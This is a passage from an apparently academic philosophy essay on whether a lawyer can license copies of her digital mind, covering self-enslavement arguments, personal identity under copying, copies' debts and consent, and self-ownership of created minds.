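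What a Kantian should think of bare permission to copy is less clear. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant condemned selling even a tooth for transplanting into someone else's mouth, and the lawyer's pattern is much more personal than a tooth. But unlike someone who sells a tooth, the lawyer loses no part of herself when the developer copies a file.

In Hegel's version of the argument, as Ellerman presents it, a thing is mine only in so far as I put my will into it, so I can give it up by withdrawing my will and leaving it to someone else. This works only for things that are "external by nature", and my personality is not external to me, so I cannot leave it to anyone. The lawyer's pattern seems to be on both sides of this line. A file on somebody's disk is external, but this one contains everything that makes her the person she is. But the lawyer doesn't attempt what Hegel thinks impossible,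 which is to vacate one's personality so that another can take it over, since she is still herself after the developer has the file.

Ellerman also quotes the political theorist Alan Ryan, who explains Kant's view that nobody can take possession of a person because her own will already occupies her. A running copy's will occupies her from her first moment, whereas a stored file has no will. So the developer may own the disk, and perhaps have rights over the file, without thereby owning anybody who runs from it.

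The purpose of the copying matters too. If the lawyer knows that the developer means to keep the copies captive, her permission helps it treat them as things, and she shares the blame, as she would if she gave a kidnapper the key to her neighbour's house. A power to permit further copying therefore troubles a Kantian more than the first permission, since the lawyer may have no idea what the third or fourth company wants her copies for. The size of the developer's share of the copies' earnings also matters. A copy who pays a tenth of her income can pursue her own aims with the rest, but one left with only enough to pay for her hardware is working entirely for the developer, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

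Defenders of self-sale usually reply that respecting a person means respecting her decisions. Nozick took this view in a passage that Block quotes with approval. He held that a person may do anything to himself, or let others do it, unless he has an obligation to a third party not to. He therefore accepted self-enslavement, although later in life he said that he had never been convinced by the conclusion but could not see how to avoid it.

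Daniel Layman, a philosopher at Davidson College, thinks Nozick could have avoided accepting self-enslavement. In *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, he starts from Nozick's idea that persons are inviolable and that they own themselves because they create themselves. Creating oneself could mean having made oneself, over the years, into the person one now is, or it could mean an activity that continues for as long as one lives. Layman thinks this continuing activity gives people ownership of themselves. A slave can no longer shape her own life, so someone who values continuous self-creation has a reason to reject enslaving oneself as well as enslaving others. He concedes that logic does not require this, so a follower of Nozick can still accept self-enslavement and has to choose.

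For copies, unlike for humans, the distinction affects whether someone else has a claim on them. If people own themselves because of what they made of themselves in the past, the lawyer has some claim on each copy, because she did the studying, formed the habits and made the decisions that the copy starts with. If they own themselves because they are still making themselves, she has no such claim, since each copy does that for herself as soon as she starts to run. Layman's reading protects the copies but doesn't prevent the lawyer from granting permission to copy, because a licence doesn't interrupt her own self-creation.

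If the copies are other people, we can reject a sale of control over them without settling the dispute between Layman and Nozick. Nozick would let a person sell himself into slavery, but not anyone else, so he would protect the copies as firmly as Kant would.

### Feinberg on how voluntary the choice must be

The philosopher Joel Feinberg was reluctant to let the law protect adults from their own voluntary choices. In "Legal Paternalism" (1971), reprinted in the anthology *Rights* (Nino, 1992), he suggested that the law may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is not voluntary enough. A dangerous, irreversible choice has to meet a much higher standard of voluntariness than a harmless one, and selling oneself into slavery has to meet about the highest.

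Barnett gives a related reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts. He doubts that people would often agree to give up control of their whole future without fraud, pressure, incompetence or some mistake. Courts will sometimes fail to notice these, and the harm of wrongly enslaving someone is so great that it may be best never to enforce such contracts. Block replies that this puts convenience before justice. He says nobody proposes to ban seduction, even though it can be hard to tell from rape.

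A ban on seduction is a poor comparison for a ban on slavery contracts, because it would spoil a large part of most people's lives, whereas hardly anyone has a good reason to become a slave, apart from someone like the father in Block's examples. A rule against slavery contracts prevents a few terrible errors and very few worthwhile agreements. A rule against all copying licences would prevent many agreements that both sides had good reason to make. A court that wrongly upheld a revocable licence would also do the lawyer far less harm than one that wrongly enslaved her.

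Copying also changes how well a person can choose. Before she signs for 1,000 copies, the lawyer could agree to one, on generous terms, and ask that copy what it is like to wake up under the contract. The first copy would be taking a risk on behalf of the others, so she would have to be able to leave the contract easily. Someone considering selling himself into slavery could not consult a version of himself who had already done it. But the developer can learn from copies too. Once it has a few hundred, it could try different offers on them until it found one that nearly all of them accepted, and then take that offer to the original. Her consent to a second licence would therefore deserve more suspicion than her consent to the first.

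Feinberg's test does not justify the developer's control over the copies. It concerns choices that harm the chooser, and if the copies are other people, the lawyer's consent cannot make their captivity acceptable, however calm and well informed she was. Each copy would have to consent for herself, both to the developer's control and to its taking any share of her earnings. She would be asked just after waking up on the developer's computer, where her choice is unlikely to be free.

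### A licence the lawyer can never cancel

None of the arguments so far rules out permission to copy. But the developer may want a licence that the lawyer cannot withdraw. That would make Mill's objection worth reconsidering, because the lawyer would again be using her freedom to give up a later use of it.

Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies less strongly to an irrevocable licence, because he objected to the seller giving up all of her future freedom, and the lawyer keeps most of hers. His presumption that people should be free to withdraw from agreements is more of a problem for the developer. He allowed a possible exception for agreements about money or money's worth, and the developer will say that a licence it bought for $1 million qualifies. But a debt concerns only money, while the licence also affects whether more people who remember the lawyer's childhood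 will come into the world, and she may reasonably care about that more than about the fee.

If she can cancel the licence and doesn't, each passing year gives some evidence that she still accepts it. An irrevocable licence is evidence only of what she wanted on the day she signed. The developer might start copy number 900 forty years later, when she knows how the first 899 have lived and badly wants to stop it. A digital mind with good backups could also live far longer than any human, so a permanent licence may bind her for much longer than a permanent contract could have bound anyone Mill had in mind. Mill discusses Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements for personal services should never bind beyond a limited time, and the case for some such limit is stronger when the parties might not die.

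Mill thought that someone who encourages another person to build plans on her promise takes on new obligations to that person, which remain if she backs out of the agreement. But he thought these obligations should affect what she may do in good conscience much more than what the law lets her do. If the developer has bought computers for copies it can no longer start, the lawyer may owe it a refund, and perhaps an apology, but she is not obliged to let it create 800 more people by copying her.

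The lawyer can't withdraw her consent for copies who are already running. Barnett considers a pilot who wants to parachute out of the plane in mid-flight. He suggests that the passengers may stop the pilot, because leaving would endanger them. If the pilot has landed safely short of the destination, it is much less clear that anyone may force him to fly the rest of the route. Copies who have not started yet are like the unflown part of the route, and the lawyer can still refuse to allow them. Copies who are already running are more like the passengers. Her right to change her mind does not extend to having the developer switch them off, because she would be ending their lives to correct her own mistake.

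Mill's objection hardly applies if the lawyer grants an irrevocable licence for a handful of copies, all started within a month, because by the time she regrets it there is little left to withdraw. The objection gets stronger with more copies and a longer licence. It applies almost in full if she has also irrevocably promised to make no backups without the developer's permission, because she would then depend on the developer with no way out, which is close to the position Mill thought nobody could freely choose.

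The table sets out the consequences of each argument, if it is sound, for each part of the deal.

| Argument | Permission to copy | Power to permit more copying | Control over running copies | Share of the copies' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill: freedom | Allowed, but doubtful if irrevocable and open-ended | Allowed, with the same doubt | Ruled out | Allowed if the copy agrees |
| Rothbard, Barnett and Kinsella: the will and the body | Allowed | Allowed, within the original limit | Ruled out | Allowed if the copy agrees |
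| Ellerman: responsibility | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed as a debt, but not as a duty to work |
| Kant and Layman: the standing of persons | Allowed, unless she knows the copies will be captives | Doubtful, because she cannot know the purpose | Ruled out | Depends on how much it leaves the copy |
| Feinberg: voluntariness | Allowed if she is well informed, with a higher standard if irrevocable | Allowed, but she needs to know more | The original's consent is not enough | Each copy must agree freely |

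## Is a copy bound by what the original agreed to?

A copy of the lawyer wakes on one of the developer's machines. The last thing she remembers is signing the contract, after deciding that $1 million was a fair price. Then she learns that the original has the money, along with the job, the spouse and the painting. If the developer shows her the contract and tells her to start work, she needs to know whether she counts as having signed it.

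### Who wakes up

The usual starting point is a case that the British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Personal Identity* (1971). A surgeon divides Parfit's brain and puts each half into a new body, and both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He might have survived as neither of them, as one, or as both, but each answer has a problem. People have lived with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it would be strange if the success of the other killed him. The two people are also exactly alike, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. Parfit did not find it absurd to say that he was both, but the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so he thought it intolerable to deny that they were different people.

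He concluded that the question of identity no longer mattered. In survival, people care about psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits, and he has that with both of the people who wake up. We normally call this identity because it usually connects one person with one later person. When it connects one person with two, we can say the original person survives as both without being identical to either.

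The lawyer's case is less symmetrical, because the original keeps running on her own machine while the developer starts the copy from a file. Someone could cite that difference to argue that the copy is a new person. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind can survive "teleportation" from one computer to another. If the copy would have been the lawyer had the original's machine burned down that night, it is odd to call the copy a different person just because the machine survived. One could reply that the lawyer would have died in the fire and the copy would have been a new person even then. That reply is consistent, but it implies that a digital mind who travels by sending a file dies and is replaced by someone new.

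Lawmakers might prefer not to decide whether a copy is the same individual as the original. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that pausing an AI system does not kill it if its weights and state are preserved. They add that their argument does not require the same weights and state, running on a different server, to be the same individual.

### What each view implies for promises and debts

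If the copy is a new person with inherited memories, she promised nothing. The signing she remembers did happen, but someone else signed. She does not owe the lawyer's old debts either, which is fair as long as the original keeps the lawyer's property. Otherwise, a debtor could defraud her creditors by copying herself, giving the copy her savings and switching off the original. A rule that debts follow property would prevent this, whether or not the copy is a new person.

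If each of the lawyer's 1,000 copies continues her along a separate branch, then each of them made the promises she made before the copying. A bank that had lent her $100,000 agreed to be repaid once, so the sensible rule is that it can collect only once, which comes to $99.90 from each of the 1,001 successors if they share the debt equally. Promises of work are harder to settle. If she had agreed to work 40 hours a week for a law firm and every successor owed the full 40, the firm would get 40,040 hours a week, but if they shared the duty equally, each would owe it less than two and a half minutes a week.

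David Lewis tried to allow for branching without giving up ordinary identity. On his account, two people were there all along and shared everything up to the operation. In the lawyer's case, this means that 1,001 people signed, including every copy. But then the number of people who signed on Monday depends on how many copies the developer starts in later years. Parfit objected that the two people's shared stage is connected to both futures, so what matters in survival still extends from one of Lewis's people to the other.

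The remaining view is that the lawyer is one person who exists wherever her pattern runs, much as a novel exists in each printed copy. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading a mind is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, which the leading theories of identity deny. Walker (2020) defends a similar account in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* because of its implications for punishment. If copies were always new people, a murderer could copy herself and delete the original, leaving only an innocent person who remembers the crime. But Walker had conceded in an earlier paper, *Personal Identity and Uploading*, that uploading preserves only the type and not the particular instance. For debts, the single-person view has much the same results as branching, but it also means that the original and her copies cannot make contracts with each other,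 so the original could not hire a copy or lend her money.

Personal identity may also run in only one direction. In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider describes Mitty, who leads a boring suburban life by day and fights crime by night. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. If copying were like this, each copy could truly say that she had signed the contract, and the lawyer could truly say while signing that she would never work on the developer's machines. The copies would then owe what the lawyer promised, although she had no selfish reason to promise carefully.

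Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, considers whether promises bind less as the person who made them changes. If identity consists of psychological connections that come in degrees, he thinks it is more plausible that a much-changed later self is free of the earlier self's commitments. This reasoning doesn't release a fresh copy, who is as close to the signer as anyone could be. If the developer starts a copy from the old file after forty years, she will resemble the woman who signed far more than the original does, and so she would be more firmly bound than the original. That is hard to believe, because the original has had the $1 million for forty years and the copy has had nothing, so closeness to the signer can't be all that makes a promise binding.

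Parfit also noticed that receiving a promise differs from making one. If I promise to help you "and all your later selves", I owe help to all of them. If I promise that all my later selves will help you, one could plausibly reply that I can bind only my present self. So whoever the copies are, the lawyer can get the developer to promise them things, such as a right to quit, even if she can't impose duties on them.

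The original may also be unable to release the developer from those promises. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who arranges to give away the land he will inherit, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it if he changes his mind. When he does, she may feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her from a promise she made to the young one. The developer would be in the wife's position if the original, now short of money, offered to cancel the copies' right to quit in return for another fee.

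### What people say about debts after a brain swap

In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) studied how people decide such questions. They first asked 289 Americans about a woman who borrows $10,000 and then needs a partial brain transplant. Participants were much more inclined to see her as a different person if she lost her conscience than if she forgot how to swim. But 87% thought she still had to repay the loan, and which of the two she had lost made no difference to their answers.

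They then described a brain swap between two people, one of whom owed $2,000. Among participants who thought the debt still existed, half wanted the bank to take the money from the account of the debtor's old body, and 21% from the account of whoever now had the debtor's brain. The wording may have encouraged people to choose the body's account, because it was already in the debtor's name. In a larger sample, among people who had understood the case, 35% assigned a fine entirely to the mind, 26% assigned it entirely to the body, and many others divided it. When asked who should go to prison, 41% chose the mind and 11% the body.

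A later experiment included a contract to work 40 hours a week. Lawyers, accountants and bank managers were more likely than other people to assign the work to the body that had signed, even when it had somebody else's brain. That suggests they would leave the copied lawyer's obligations with the original, who is still on the same machine. But after a brain swap only one person remembers signing, and none of these experiments tested a case where 1,001 people do.

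Legal theory does not settle whether a copy is bound by the original's agreements. In *Legal Personal Identity*, Toomey observes that scholars mostly assume private law identifies people by their bodies, but he argues that it implicitly relies on something closer to the stories people tell about their own lives. Signing the contract is part of the original's story and of every copy's, so this approach does not distinguish between them.

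### Control over the copy, whoever she is

Whether a copy is the same person as the lawyer who signed may not matter to whether the developer can rightfully control the copy. If they are the same person, she has sold herself into captivity, and the arguments against selling oneself into slavery apply. If they are different people, the lawyer has signed away control of someone who never consented.

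Block would accept the first possibility, since he would enforce slavery contracts. He would still have to show that the copy is the signer. If she is, she has as good a claim to the $1 million as the original, so the original could not keep the whole fee while the copies did all the work.

On Parfit's view, there may be no true answer to whether the copy is the signer, but this doesn't help the developer, who still needs the lawyer's consent to count as the copy's. To the extent that it does, the copy has given herself away, and otherwise someone else has given her away. Neither is a good ground for holding a person captive, even in combination.

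Someone who thinks the lawyer is one person in 1,001 places has a better reply. One instance of her still goes home every evening, so perhaps she has only sold some of her time, as employees do. Parfit imagines a student in a maths exam who can disconnect the two halves of his brain, try a different method with each, and then reconnect them and remember doing both. If a copy's memories returned to the original after an hour of work, that hour would be rather like overtime. But Hanson mentions merging copies only as something people might learn to do at the end of the upload era, and without merging, a captive instance gets no benefit from the free one's evenings.

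The developer could make the more modest claim that the copy is bound by an ordinary employment contract. People can commit to a job for a year or two without becoming slaves, because they can leave and at worst pay damages. Such a contract could apply to the copy from the moment she wakes if she is the signer, but not if she is someone else, just as the lawyer couldn't sign her sister up for a job. Even if the contract is valid and she quits, the developer has only a claim for money and can't keep her on the machine.

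### Dividing the $1 million

If the copies have as good a claim to the fee as the original, an equal division among the 1,001 successors gives each about $999. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that is less than four days' pay. The original would also have to set money aside for copies who do not exist yet. If the developer has started only 200, dividing the whole fee among the 201 lawyers now running would give each of them $4,975 and leave nothing for the 800 still to be made.

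Suppose instead that the original keeps the whole fee, and that the lawyer treats signing as a gamble. She reasons that 1,001 people will remember this moment and that she is equally likely to wake as any of them. Her chance of being the original, who keeps the fee, is then about 0.1%. Her expected share is still $999, the same amount an equal division would guarantee her, and most people would prefer the guarantee.

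Parfit's question about the divided brain, what could make him one person rather than the other, challenges this reasoning. When someone buys a lottery ticket, there will be a fact about whether that ticket wins. If nothing could make the lawyer copy 417 rather than copy 12, there is no such fact about which copy she will be, and it is unclear what the 0.1% is a chance of. Parfit (1993), replying to a critic, confirmed that he took identity to be indeterminate in cases of division. People who think the copies are new persons also reject the figure, but they would say it is wrong because the lawyer is certain to remain the original and keep the money.

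Even if she can assign chances, they need not be equal. Bostrom and Shulman note that some theories give more weight to some moments of experience than to others, and they count a longer experience as more experience. Suppose that each copy runs for one hour and the original lives another fifty years. The original then lives about 99.8% of the total hours that she and the copies live after signing. If the lawyer uses that figure as her chance of keeping the money, the gamble looks excellent, and it looks better the sooner the developer ends the copies' lives, which is a reason to distrust weighting the chances by hours lived.

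The 0.1% makes more sense after the copying. Suppose the lawyer sleeps through it, and she and all 1,000 copies wake in identical rooms, not knowing who is who. Each of them is in fact either the original or a copy, and can reasonably put her chance of being the original at 0.1%. By then it is too late to change the contract, but before signing, the lawyer can ask what she would hope to have signed if she woke up in one of those rooms. She can answer that question without deciding whether the copies are her, and it would lead most people to share the fee or insist on better terms for the copies.

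### Agreeing after waking

A copy could also agree to the contract herself once she is awake. Her consent counts whether she is the signer confirming her earlier decision or a new person deciding for the first time. Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent.

Company law deals with a similar problem when founders sign a lease for a company that does not exist yet. In American law, the company generally owes no rent until it has been formed and adopts the lease, and the landlord can hold the founders to it in the meantime. The lawyer could likewise promise the developer that the copies will work, leave each copy free to adopt or reject that promise, and refund $1,000 for each one who declines.

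*Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023), a reply to Walker, also uses agency law, the law about people who act for others, to argue that a person can be guilty of an act without being the person who committed it. That may work for crimes, but an agent who signs a contract normally needs authority from the person she signs for, and no copy existed to give the lawyer that authority when she signed.

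The developer can't assume that a copy will make the same choice as the signer just because they share values and habits of thought, since the copy is choosing in a different situation. The lawyer accepted a deal in which she kept her money, job and spouse, while the copy has to decide whether to accept it without them. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on one of Nick Bostrom's books, a commenter points out that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happens to them. The developer should be wary of such people, because their copies will also be egoists and will have no reason to act for the original's benefit.

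A copy's agreement means nothing if the developer will switch her off for refusing. To refuse freely, she needs another computer to run on, money to pay for it while she looks for work, and time to think. Her $999, if she gets it, may not last long. The lawyer could do more for her by having the original contract require the developer to keep running any copy who refuses until she finds a job elsewhere.

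Even free and informed agreement may not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could engineer an AI's consent, or that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliant workers. A developer could interview 10,000 lawyers to find the one whose copies would never refuse anything. Those copies might all agree sincerely, but because the developer chose them for their compliance, their agreement would not be evidence that the terms were fair.

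### Loans to copies and to their families

A copy who rejects the contract still needs a machine. She could buy one with the kind of start-up loan Hanson envisions for copies. The lender could be the original or anyone else, and might share more of the risk than an ordinary lender does. To discourage copies from defaulting on purpose, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse credit to any copy if another copy of the same mind had done so, or lend to all of a mind's copies as a group. He notes that the law would have to allow both practices.

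If the copy is the lawyer, she owes any loan that the lawyer took out for this purpose. If she is a new person, she starts life in debt for something she never agreed to buy, and it would be fairer to charge her rent from the day she chooses to stay. Either way, the loan differs from a human's, because a human who goes bankrupt doesn't lose her brain. Hanson writes of copies who run out of money and face eviction from the machines that serve as their brains. A lender that can repossess the machine can threaten the borrower's life, and she may agree to almost any terms of work to keep it from doing so.

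A lender who refuses credit to a defaulter's family of copies has some justification. A copy who split from the defaulter last month probably has the same attitude to debt, and the lender may reasonably take that into account, though the evidence gets weaker as the two diverge. Making that copy repay what the defaulter borrowed is much harder to justify.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI might share some rights and responsibilities, for example in intellectual property or a reputation. They argue that we already hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two instances may be more closely related than a person is to her distant past self. The comparison is persuasive for what the original did before the copying, since all the copies remember doing it. It is weaker for what one copy does later, because the others did not choose it and could not have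 stopped it, however alike they are.

In a footnote, Hanson calls it viable, though perhaps not the best arrangement, to hold all copies responsible for the actions of any one of them. If the punishment were a fine, families of copies could insure against it. A $1 million fine shared among 1,001 copies would cost each $999. But insurance would not make the innocent copies guilty, and the system could hardly work for crimes that deserve prison.

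Another commenter in the reading group proposed treating all copies of one person as a single legal unit, with one vote and shared liability, which could govern itself as it liked. The commenter argued that even a dictatorship might be fair, because the copies had decided before they split whether to dominate one another. A critic asked about someone who arranges, just before copying herself, for one copy to be abused for another's benefit. The arrangement fails if the abused copy can appeal to the law, but if she can't, the other copies can do to her what no outsider may do. She should be able to appeal, because the reason the developer may not hold her captive applies whether she or someone else made the arrangement.

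Copies could share debts more safely through a company that each of them chose to join. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the questions of which instance would be the legal person if someone copied an AI, and whose obligations would survive if two AIs merged. It notes that making a corporation the legal person, instead of the AI itself, can avoid these questions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose such a corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, so a copy without one could not commit the others to anything. Copies who own themselves would presumably want to own the company as well. A bank could then lend to the company, and a copy who had never joined would owe the bank nothing.

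## Who owns a copy made under licence, and who may license the next one?

Copies can turn down the developer's contract, or form a company of their own, only if they own themselves. The developer might dispute this, because it made each copy on its own machine, from a pattern it had paid to use, and people generally own what they make. Believers in self-ownership have faced a similar difficulty for more than three centuries, because parents make their children and so would seem to own them.

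### If people own what they make

1. Each person owns herself, including her labour.
2. Anyone who makes a thing from her own labour and materials owns it.
3. Parents make their children from their own labour and materials.
4. So parents own their children, and nobody with parents starts life owning herself.

Philosophers call this the paradox of universal self-ownership, because the first premise helps prove a conclusion that contradicts it. The seventeenth-century royalist Sir Robert Filmer welcomed a conclusion of this kind. According to Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, Filmer held that God made Adam and gave him ownership of the human species, and that this title passed down the male line to one living man, who is the rightful absolute monarch and the only person who owns himself.

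John Locke wrote his *First Treatise of Government* against Filmer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick suggests that Locke had to answer Filmer because Locke's own theory of property also seemed to imply that parents own their children. Locke replied that parents do not understand or control the whole process that produces a child, so they are not its makers in the sense that gives ownership. Nozick objects that someone who plants and waters a seed doesn't understand the whole process either, yet Locke would let her own the tree. Locke also said that our real maker is God, but on his view God made the plants and animals too, and people may own those. Nozick thinks two replies remain promising, though he does not work out either. A follower of Locke could argue that something about persons prevents their makers from owning them, or that making a child is not the kind of production that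 creates property.

Locke's reply would protect a copy even less than it protects a child, because the developer chooses when and on which machine the copy starts, and gets exactly the mind it ordered. The developer may not understand how the copy's pattern works, but a printer can own a stack of books without understanding them.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin used the paradox to argue against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). A woman can buy sperm or get it as a gift, and then needs only her own body and food to make a baby. By Nozick's principles, she owns the baby because she made it entirely from things she owns. The dissertation *Self-Ownership, Property Right and Freedom* explains that this ownership would let her keep her child as a slave for life, sell it, or kill and eat it. The developer is in much the same position as the mother in Okin's example.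 It bought permission to use the pattern as she might buy sperm, and it supplied the machine and electricity as she supplied her body and food.

Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, argues that Okin found a repugnant implication, not a contradiction. Andersson suggests that mothers may own their children only until the children become moral subjects, who can plan their own lives and then own themselves. But Andersson adds that the ownership might equally last for life, just as an employer goes on owning what an employee produced. This uncertainty matters more for copies than for children, because a copy of the lawyer is an adult from her first second. If ownership ends at moral maturity, the developer never owns her, and if it doesn't, the developer owns her permanently, so anyone who claims that it ends there has to explain why.

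We could drop the second premise, as the dissertation does. It keeps self-ownership but denies that producing something is enough to make it yours. This removes the developer's claim, but also one reason for thinking that people own the chairs they build. Steiner objects to this kind of solution, asking why any other work should give anyone a title to anything if the work of conceiving, bearing and raising a child gives the parents none.

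### Steiner on the part that nobody made

Steiner starts from the fact that everything people make has ingredients. The maker's title to the product is only as good as her title to those ingredients. One ingredient of a child is germ-line genetic information, which the egg and sperm carry. The parents inherited it from distant ancestors who were neither persons nor made by persons, so Steiner classes it as a natural resource, like land or oil.

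Parents therefore cannot base their title to a child on self-ownership and labour alone. The title also depends on the rules for owning natural resources, which can limit it. Steiner suggests that one limit is the familiar one, that parental rights end when the child becomes an adult capable of moral agency. Until then the parents have authority over the child, which explains why Steiner, and not his three-year-old son, should pay for the damage the boy does.

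Steiner holds that people who take natural resources owe everyone else an equal share of their value, so he proposes to tax parents on the value of the genetic information they use and put the money in a global fund. Shnayderman (2019), in *Germ-Line Genetic Information as a Natural Resource*, doubts that anyone could set the tax, because the value of the information in an egg depends on which sperm fertilises it. Copying would at least avoid that difficulty, since the pattern being copied is already complete and the developer has paid $1,000 for each use of it.

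If the lawyer is an upload, Steiner's solution seems to protect her copies. Her brain grew under the direction of her genes, so every copy contains something that no person made. The developer's title to a copy can therefore be limited, and because the copy is already an adult when she wakes, that title ends immediately.

Steiner's argument is harder to apply to an AI with no human ancestor. People designed its network, wrote the text it learned from and built the chips. The silicon came out of the ground, but so did the metal in a chair's nails, and nobody thinks that prevents someone from owning the chair. If children are not property because of their genetic information, a wholly manufactured mind has no equivalent protection, and neither do its copies. Steiner knew that people might one day synthesise genetic information, and he adapted his argument to that possibility in 1999. But the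 chair also exposes a gap in his original argument, because a natural ingredient allows for some limit on the maker's title without explaining why that title should end at adulthood. For that, Steiner relies on a separate claim, that nobody can own an owner. If that claim is true, it protects any mind capable of owning things, whatever its ingredients, and the argument no longer needs the genes.

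### Whether the lawyer still owns her own pattern

Steiner's solution could also weaken the lawyer's title to what she is licensing. If her genetic information is a natural resource, everyone has an equal claim to the value of part of her pattern. Steiner thinks we should separate the sources of a talent. Luciano Pavarotti's voice came partly from his own discipline, partly from the training his parents arranged and partly from genetic luck, and only the luck counts as nature's contribution. The lawyer's knowledge of contract law comes from years of study, but a quick memory may be partly luck.

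This costs the lawyer some money but leaves her right to refuse intact. Steiner lets people keep natural resources as long as they share the value, and he charges the parents who use the genetic information, not the child who carries it. For a copy, the developer would presumably pay. If a tenth of the $1,000 price reflected the lawyer's genes, the developer would owe the global fund $100 a copy and would probably offer the lawyer less to compensate. She would still own her pattern in the sense that matters here, because nobody could copy it without her permission.

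The threat is more serious for a manufactured AI, because its whole pattern is the product of other people's work. Steiner wants to preserve the principle that people own what their work produces. The company that trained the AI could therefore claim the pattern, and no natural ingredient would limit that claim. Anyone who thinks the AI owns its own pattern needs a reason that does not depend on who did the work.

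### Woollard on fruit that is a person

Woollard (2016), in *I, Me, Mine*, uses the name "Fruit Principle" for the rule that whoever owns a thing owns its fruits, unless she gives them up. The owner of a tree, for example, normally owns its apples. Woollard points out that the rule causes trouble even for people who have never thought about self-ownership. In one of her examples, a farmer's cows evolve until they speak English, and one of them wants to study philosophy at university. In another, scientists use materials from a privately owned laboratory to build a sentient, self-conscious robot with some idea of the life she would like to live. It would be absurd to say that the farmer owns the cow's body or that the scientists own the robot's. Since ordinary property leads to the same absurd result as self-ownership, Woollard blames the Fruit Principle.

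Woollard replaces that rule with a weaker one. An owner gets the fruits of her property unless she has given them up, somebody else has a better title, or nobody can own them, as might be true of an ecosystem or a cure for a terrible disease. Woollard then argues that each person has a better title to her own body than anyone else, except possibly somebody to whom she has legitimately transferred it. A person acts through her body, the world acts on her through it, and much of how her life goes depends on what happens to it. Nobody else has that relation to it, including the people who made it. If other people's claims to her body came before her own, she could hardly make a plan with a reasonable chance of finishing it.

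The developer closely resembles the scientists with the robot, except that it also paid for a pattern. On Woollard's view the payment makes no difference. Paying $1 billion and building a special machine for every copy might give the developer a claim on a thing, but a copy is a person, and her title to herself defeats any title that comes from making or paying for her. Only a title based on her own later consent might defeat hers. Woollard leaves open whether even that is possible, though she is inclined to think that voluntary slavery is wrong.

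The lawyer might also claim to own each copy because it is made of her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes Hall's similar argument that genetic parents have a claim to a child because they own the genetic material. One reply is that the material of the child's body comes from the woman who carries it, while the genetic parents supply only its form, and it is not obvious that form should count for more. In copying, the lawyer supplies all of the form and the developer all of the matter. A better reply to Hall is that the child owns herself. The copy can give the same reply to both the lawyer and the developer, so we don't have to rank their contributions.

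Woollard's argument also applies to the machine the copy runs on. She allows that a pacemaker or an artificial limb can be part of somebody's body, depending on how closely it is integrated and how strong a claim other people have on it. A copy who can move to another computer is only loosely attached to her current one, and the developer has a good claim to it. So the developer owns the machine and the copy owns herself. Their relationship is like that of a landlord and a tenant, except that the developer can stop the copy's thoughts by turning off the power.

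Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, raises a further problem for anyone who exempts persons from the rule that makers own what they make. The exemption seems to take from a mother, without her consent, something she made from her own property, and libertarians reject involuntary transfers almost everywhere else. This is a fair challenge about children, but the developer can hardly use it. The food a mother buys becomes her child's flesh, whereas the developer still has its file and machine after the copy starts. The developer also knew that it was making a person. The lawyer can write into the licence that every copy owns herself, so that the developer gives up any claim voluntarily.

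A developer might own a file that nobody has run, in the restricted way that Woollard thinks parents own an early embryo. On Woollard's view, the parents' ownership gradually turns into trusteeship as the embryo develops, but a stored file doesn't develop, so the developer might keep this ownership until it starts a copy from the file. Andersson would probably object, because she argues that the potential to become a moral subject is enough for self-ownership, and the file needs only a computer to become one. That seems too strong, since it would give every unused backup a claim to itself. But a copy who has already lived and is now paused is also stored as a file, and she still owns herself, just as a patient does under anaesthetic, so two almost identical files on one disk could have different owners.

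### 1,001 people who can sell the same thing

If a self-owning mind owns the pattern it runs on, then each copy owns that pattern too, because the copy is also a self-owning mind running on it. Although the original could object that it did the studying, a copy needs backups as much as the original does. If the original alone owned the pattern, every copy would need the original's permission to survive a crash.

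So after the developer has made all its copies, 1,001 people own the pattern as it was on the day the lawyer signed. Suppose each of them may license it on her own. A second company wants 1,000 contract lawyers, and the original asks for $1 million. One copy offers the same pattern for $900,000 and another for $500,000. Each can fill the whole order, because copying the pattern does not use it up. So the price will fall towards the least that any of the 1,001 will accept.

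The seller of a licence might accept very little for it. Suppose 1,000 more lawyers on the market would cut the pay of each of the 1,001 existing ones by $500 a year. Together they would lose $500,500 a year, but the seller would lose only $500 of that. An offer of $10,000 would cover her own loss for twenty years, so she may well accept it even though the sale is terrible for the group.

The limit in the original's contract is no more secure than the price. If the developer wants 10,000 more copies and the original refuses, it can ask the existing copies until one agrees. The original also can't promise that the developer will be the only company with copies of her. She can promise not to license anyone else herself and offer a refund if a copy does, but she then bears the financial risk of decisions made by 1,000 other people. If each copy independently had a one in a thousand chance of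 selling a licence in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%.

The copies share her character, which helps her a little. If she would keep a promise of exclusivity out of loyalty, they might all keep it too, whether or not it binds them. But their finances may differ, and if even one falls behind on her hardware bills and sells a licence, the exclusivity ends.

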